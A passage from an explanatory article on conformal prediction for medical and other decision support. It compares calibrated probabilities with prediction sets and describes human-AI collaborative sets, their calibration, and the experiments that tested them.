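The weighting works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. At a real clinic, doctors may order biopsies for moles that felt hard or looked worse in person, and those patients would have done worse for reasons the records don't show. The method is therefore most reliable with data from randomised experiments.

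Zheng and Jin tested it on one such experiment, in which a retailer had sent a promotional email to a random two-thirds of 64,000 customers. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website. They assigned sending an email a score of 0.90 if the customer visited and 0.10 if not. Sending no email scored 0.40 if the customer stayed away and 0.25 if they visited anyway. Across miss rates from 2% to 20%, the new method guaranteed a higher average score than RAC did with a single set, because it more often ruled out a visit by customers who got no email at low miss rates and sent more emails at higher ones.

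The comparison is between the minimum scores each method guaranteed, not the scores customers produced, so a method with better guarantees could in principle have the same results as one with weaker guarantees. In a simulation with three actions and four outcomes, RAC also fell slightly short of its target coverage because its single set did not account for the effect of the action.

Even policy-coupled coverage averages over all the recommended actions. A hospital might want the guarantee to hold separately for patients told to wait, since no one investigates their moles further. Zheng and Jin cite concurrent work from 2026 on guarantees for each action in problems where the action does not change the outcome.

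### When to show probabilities

With calibrated probabilities, unlike with sets alone, a doctor can multiply each possible loss by its probability, add up the results for each action, and pick the action with the lowest total. Suppose 100 of the clinic's 300 moles with both labels each have a 3% chance of being malignant. A doctor who sees the probabilities would let those patients wait, which reduces their total loss from 103 to 60 and the clinic's from 445 to 402.

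Probabilities also work for patients whose losses differ. If a biopsy is riskier for one patient, with a loss of 3 if the mole is benign and 4 if it is malignant, the doctor should order it only if the chance of malignancy exceeds about 16%. She can apply that cut-off directly to a probability. Under the worst-case rule, she would still order a biopsy whenever the set contains both labels, and sets designed for one table of losses may work poorly with another. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one set could serve several people with different losses.

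A probability is also easier than a prediction set to combine with information the model lacks. Suppose the patient says the mole has grown, and growth is 4.5 times as common for malignant moles as for benign ones that look the same. The doctor can update the model's 3% to about 12% and order a biopsy, whereas at 3% she would have waited. The set {benign, malignant} gives her no starting point for this calculation, though she still knows that growth makes cancer more likely.

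All of this requires probabilities that are close to the truth, which neural networks often don't produce. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of labels. Calibration is realistic for a yes-or-no question about a mole, difficult with ten diagnoses, and impractical with 1,000 categories. Both X-ray studies used one of the less demanding forms, decision calibration, which makes the probabilities reliable for a particular set of decisions. Prediction sets keep their coverage guarantee even if the probabilities used to build them are inaccurate.

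#### What experiments with people show

No published trial seems to have given one group calibrated probabilities and another prediction sets while penalizing some errors more than others. The tests by Kiyani and colleagues and by Wang and Dobriban compare automatic policies, so they show what each kind of information makes possible if people use it according to the theory.

The closest evidence from human participants comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared a top-10 list that showed probabilities with a conformal set that did not. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* puts the difference in accuracy at only four percentage points on the altered photographs, where sets had their biggest advantage. All errors counted equally in that experiment, so we can infer little from it about a choice between a biopsy and waiting.

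People may not use probabilities as the theory assumes. Someone who rounds a 3% chance of cancer down to zero would act as if it were impossible, but seeing "malignant" in a set might make them consider it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* suggests that sets could lead such people to vary their decisions more, and that showing possibilities concretely may help, as it has in research on how people read probabilities.

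#### Choosing a display

When there are two possible actions and only two or three possible labels, a designer with enough data should probably show calibrated probabilities and the threshold at which the better action changes. For example, "3% chance of malignancy; a biopsy is worthwhile above about 5%" is more useful than the set {benign, malignant}. If the losses are hard to quantify, the designer can leave out the threshold and let the doctor judge whether a biopsy is worthwhile.

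With dozens of possible labels, showing a doctor both the prediction set and a probability for each label in it seems better than showing only one. The set gives her a manageable list, and the probabilities help her weigh the risks. The designer has to check the two separately, because calibrating the set's threshold doesn't correct the probabilities. If the probabilities are unreliable, leaving them out is safer than letting a doctor base a biopsy decision on an inaccurate 3% estimate.

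Giving serious but unlikely conditions their own thresholds makes the sets list them often enough, and displaying them separately from the likely diagnoses would make it clear why a condition with a 2% chance is included. Showing how much evidence supports a probability would also help. A 3% estimate based on 30 similar moles is much less certain than one based on 30,000, and a doctor who knew that an estimate was based on only 30 might take a second photograph before deciding.

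Researchers could test these displays fairly cheaply by paying participants according to a table of losses like the one for the mole. Each participant would see probabilities, a set or both, and researchers would compare each group's average loss with the lowest loss possible given what that group saw. If people with sets did badly, this comparison would show whether the sets lacked the necessary information or people had used them poorly.

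## Sets that start from the person's own judgement

In the designs described so far, the model goes first and the person responds to its output. If a patient mentions a long flight and a swollen leg, that may affect which diagnosis the doctor picks, but it can't change the set she picks from. The order can be reversed, so that the doctor first lists the diagnoses she thinks possible without seeing the model's output. The system then removes those the model gives a very low probability and adds any she missed that the model rates highly.

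### Two requirements

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for such a system. H is the person's set, C is the final set and y is the true label.

- **Rarely drop a true answer that the person had:** P[y ∉ C | y ∈ H] ≤ ε.
- **Often recover a true answer that the person missed:** P[y ∈ C | y ∉ H] ≥ 1 − δ.

The designer chooses ε and δ, and the aim is to meet both requirements with the smallest possible sets. Noorani and colleagues call a failure of the first requirement counterfactual harm, meaning that a true label disappears from a list, whatever the person answers afterwards. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* uses the same term for a wrong final answer from someone who would have been right alone.

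If the person's own sets contain the truth with probability h, and the system only just meets both requirements, the coverage of the final sets is

h × (1 − ε) + (1 − h) × (1 − δ).

With h = 80%, ε = 5% and δ = 30%, coverage is 76% + 14% = 90%. The same settings would be a bad choice for a specialist whose own lists contain the true diagnosis 98% of the time. Her coverage could fall to 94.5%, because the system would drop more true diagnoses than it could recover.

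### Two thresholds for one patient

Adding a label makes the set longer by one and raises the chance that it includes the true label by p, the added label's probability. This increase helps only with the first requirement if the person listed the label, and only with the second if they didn't. Each requirement therefore gets its own weight, and a label belongs in the set if p times the relevant weight is at least 1. For example, if the weight is 25 for labels on the person's list and 2.5 for other labels, a listed label stays if its probability is at least 0.04, and an unlisted label is added if its probability is at least 0.40.

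Suppose the doctor has heard about the flight and the swollen leg, and lists pulmonary embolism and asthma for the patient with the cough. (The numbers for this patient are again invented.)

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | On the doctor's list | Probability needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.46 | No | 0.40 | Added |
| Bronchitis | 0.27 | No | 0.40 | Left out |
| Heart failure | 0.14 | No | 0.40 | Left out |
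| Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | Yes | 0.04 | Kept |
| Asthma | 0.03 | Yes | 0.04 | Removed |

The final set contains pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. An ordinary conformal set would have to contain four diagnoses to include the embolism, since three others have higher probabilities.

Noorani and colleagues prove that two thresholds give the smallest sets if the model's probabilities are correct. The proof assumes that the doctor's list is determined by the information the model has. But the flight and the leg may not be in the patient's record, and if the doctor lists an embolism because of them, that is a reason to raise the model's probability of 0.05. The lower threshold for her labels allows for this only roughly. A model that used her list to revise its probabilities might produce better sets. Calibration enforces the two requirements even if the probabilities are wrong, so they don't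 depend on this part of the proof.

### Calibrating the thresholds

The calibration data must include the person's own set for every case. Suppose a hospital has a doctor's list of possible diagnoses for each of 98 patients, and the list contained the true diagnosis for 79 of them. The hospital divides the patients by whether the list contained the true diagnosis, then uses the usual conformal procedure in each group, with one minus the predicted probability as the score.

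1. For the 79 patients whose diagnosis was on the list, ε = 5% gives position 80 × 0.95 = 76. If the 76th smallest score is 0.96, the doctor's labels need a probability of at least 0.04.
2. For the 19 patients whose diagnosis was missing, δ = 30% gives position 20 × 0.70 = 14. If the 14th smallest score is 0.60, other labels need at least 0.40.

The second threshold is much less certain because it depends on only 19 patients. By the formula for ordinary calibration, the true recovery rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the rate of keeping the doctor's correct diagnoses. The problem is worse for more accurate doctors, whose lists omit the correct diagnosis less often. If the omission rate is only 5%, the hospital needs about 2,000 patients to collect 100 omissions.

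The guarantee also assumes that people keep making lists in the same way, but a doctor who notices that the system reliably adds common diagnoses might start listing only rare ones. Noorani and colleagues call this "Human-to-AI Adaptation", and offer an online version that adjusts a threshold after each case, much as Gibbs and Candès's rule does. Each case changes only one of the two thresholds, depending on whether the person's set contained the truth. With a step size η of 0.05 and δ = 30%, failing to recover a missed diagnosis raises the threshold of 0.60 by 0.05 × 0.70 to 0.635, so the system adds an unlisted diagnosis for the next patient if its probability is at least 0.365. Recovering the missed diagnosis would instead lower the threshold by 0.05 × 0.30 to 0.585.

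Like that rule, this version needs the true diagnosis after every case but no assumption about how patients or doctors change. Its guarantee is weaker for the rarer group. If the doctor missed the diagnosis for 200 of the first 1,000 patients, the sets' miss rate is guaranteed to be within 2.6 percentage points of its target for diagnoses the doctor listed and within 10.4 points for those the doctor missed.

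### Experiments without live participants

Nobody wrote a list for the 2025 experiments. Noorani and colleagues made the "person's" sets from existing data or simulated them, in three ways:

- **Photographs.** They used the noisy photographs in 16 categories from the earlier studies, with VGG-19 as the classifier. The person's set was the one or two labels that people had chosen most often for each photograph.
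- **Diagnoses.** They used DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records, and took the one or two likeliest diagnoses from the list that a rule-based program had attached to each record. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5, though the appendix gives some of the same results under the name GPT-5-mini.
- **Crime rates.** They simulated a person's estimate of a community's violent crime rate by adding random noise to the true rate, then put an interval around it.

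The next table gives coverage and average set size for the first two tasks. The model-alone column shows ordinary conformal sets calibrated to about the same coverage as the collaborative sets.

| Task and person's set | Person alone | Collaborative set | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, noise 95, one label | 92.6%, 1.00 | 97.6%, 1.43 | 97.6%, 2.27 |
| Photographs, noise 95, two labels | 96.1%, 2.00 | 98.3%, 1.77 | 98.3%, 2.10 |
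| Photographs, noise 125, one label | 72.5%, 1.00 | 88.2%, 1.36 | 88.3%, 1.48 |
| Photographs, noise 125, two labels | 80.1%, 2.00 | 90.2%, 1.49 | 90.7%, 1.65 |
| Diagnoses, GPT-4o, one label | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
| Diagnoses, GPT-4o, two labels | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |
| Diagnoses, GPT-5, one label | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| Diagnoses, GPT-5, two labels | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |

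The collaborative sets had higher coverage than the person's sets in every row, and were smaller than the model's. In all the reported diagnosis settings, they were 39% to 84% smaller than the model's own sets with GPT-4o, the weaker model, but only 10% to 18% smaller with the stronger one. The benefit of the person's input may shrink further as models improve, unless the person has information that the model lacks.

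Some of the differences for photographs are uncertain. At noise level 95, the model alone seems to need more labels for 97.6% coverage than for 98.3%, which can only be due to the random splits of the data. The size of the collaborative sets in the second row also had a standard deviation of 0.44 labels across splits, more than the difference of 0.33 from the model alone.

For crime rates, the lower-quality simulated person's intervals had 76.0% coverage. Combining them with the model's intervals raised coverage to 86.2%, and the combined intervals were about 4% narrower than the model's own at the same coverage. With a better simulated person, whose intervals had 87.2% coverage, the combination reached 94.8%, and its intervals were 13% narrower than the model's at that coverage.

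These stand-ins probably make the method look better than it would with one real person. A group's most common answer is usually more accurate than an individual's. At noise level 125, it was right for 72.5% of photographs, while individuals were right 60.3% of the time. The errors in the simulated crime estimates are unrelated to the model's errors, which is ideal for combining the two. Real people tend to struggle with the same cases that models often get wrong, so combining their judgement with a model's would help less.

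Noorani and colleagues also tested the online version on data that changed over time. In separate tests, the noise fell, the person began listing three labels instead of two, the patients got older, and the photographs showed kinds of animal absent from the calibration data. The online thresholds kept the error rates close to their targets, while the error rates with fixed thresholds drifted away.

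### From one exchange to a conversation

In 2026, Noorani and colleagues extended the method to several rounds. In each round, the person proposes a set and can write a message, and the system replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop, and the system then learns the true answer. The system can use the whole conversation when it calculates probabilities, so the doctor's message about the flight can raise the probability of an embolism.

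The user specifies what counts as harm and what counts as a failure to help, along with a maximum rate for each. A harm rule says when the system's set must contain the true answer. For example, it could apply in a round if:

- the person's current set contains the true answer,
- the person's last two sets both contain it, or
- any of the person's sets so far has contained it.

Suppose the doctor lists an embolism in the first round and drops it in the second. Only the last of these three rules requires the system to include the embolism in the second round if it is the true diagnosis. This broader rule keeps correct diagnoses that the doctor has abandoned, but probably makes the sets larger.

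Ordinary calibration on past cases doesn't work here, because the system's set in one round influences the person's next set. The online method keeps the thresholds fixed during each conversation and updates them at the end. One failure in any round counts as an error for the whole case. After T cases, the average harm rate is at most

ε + (1 + η) / (η × T),

and the same formula with δ limits the failures to help. With η = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the second term is 2.1 percentage points. The guarantee holds however the person behaves.

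The limits now refer to shares of all cases, whereas the 2025 limits applied separately to cases where the person's list included the truth and cases where it didn't. If the doctor's final list omits the truth in 40% of cases, a limit of δ = 50% allows the system to miss the truth in all of them.

### Tests of the conversations

The first test of the extension used language models as both physician and assistant. GPT-4o-mini played the physician, who saw the patient's demographics and first symptoms, and DeepSeek-Chat played the assistant, which had further clinical evidence. They discussed each DDXPlus patient for up to six rounds. Error rates settled near their targets. The simulated physician abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the designers allowed more harm, and recovered more of the diagnoses it had missed when they required more help.

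This is weak evidence about doctors. The instructions told the simulated physician that the assistant had evidence the physician could not see, and not to repeat its previous answer "stubbornly". A model with those instructions will tend to follow the assistant.

The second test had 50 live participants from Prolific, who completed 1,000 trials in total. Each person saw a picture of scattered shapes for one second and guessed the number of shapes of one kind, as a range of three consecutive numbers. A Gemini model, given a badly degraded copy of the picture, supplied the probabilities for the system's set. The person then saw the picture for another half-second and revised the range. The system gave a second set, and the person gave a final range.

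The study randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the system.

| Version | Limit on harm | Limit on failures to help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

People made errors more often when the system did. In version A, people whose first range contained the right number abandoned it in 35.3% of trials where the system made a harm error, compared with 5.1% of the other trials. In version B, people who had missed the right number found it in only 35.8% of trials where the system's set included it, and in 6.4% of trials where it did not.

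These comparisons don't prove that the sets caused the changes, because the system probably omits the answer more often on harder pictures, where people are also less sure. The 35.3% is also imprecise, because Version A had about 330 trials and a 5% limit on harm, which suggests only about 17 harm errors.

Comparing the versions is fairer because the study assigned people to them at random. People abandoned correct answers more often with version B than with A, and recovered missed answers more often with A than with C. This supports the claim that designers can influence people's decisions by changing the limits, though only about 17 people used each version. The study had no group working without a model, so it can't show whether any version made people more accurate than they would have been alone.

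### Independence, effort and the final choice

Asking for the person's set first keeps the model from influencing their initial judgement. Noorani and colleagues cite a 2022 study of clinical imaging, *Who Goes First?*, which found that diagnostic agreement depended on whether a model's results were shown before or after a provisional judgement. The model can still influence people once they see its set, as the abandoned answers in the counting task suggest. Neither of the two papers compared the same people's decisions in both orders, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

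The person must judge every case before the model can help, so the system couldn't save time by automatically accepting sets that contain only one label.

One response is to ask for a person's judgement only where it is likely to change something. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, study a system that sends some of a model's answers to a reviewer, who confirms or corrects them. The best rule is to send an answer when

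probability of a correction > α + β × cost of the review.

Here α is a base threshold, unrelated to the miss rate, and β raises it for longer reviews. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.005 per second, a 20-second review is worthwhile if the chance of a correction exceeds 30%, but a two-minute review needs a chance above 80%. The online method keeps within a budget and limits unnecessary reviews, but it does not guarantee a limit on how many errors go unreviewed, because nobody learns the right answer for unreviewed cases. The reviewer sees the model's answer first, so this design saves effort but loses the independent first judgement.

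A collaborative system still outputs a set, and someone has to act on it. The patient with the cough may have pneumonia or an embolism, and the doctor must decide which to treat or test for. The 2025 experiments measured only coverage and set size, so they don't show how often people would choose correctly from these sets.

Removing labels is particularly risky if the doctor must answer from the final set, because she could lose a correct diagnosis she had thought of herself. The designer can prevent this by setting ε to zero, so the system only adds to her list. In the example, asthma would stay and the set would have three diagnoses instead of two. The extra length matters less than in an ordinary set, because she has already considered asthma.
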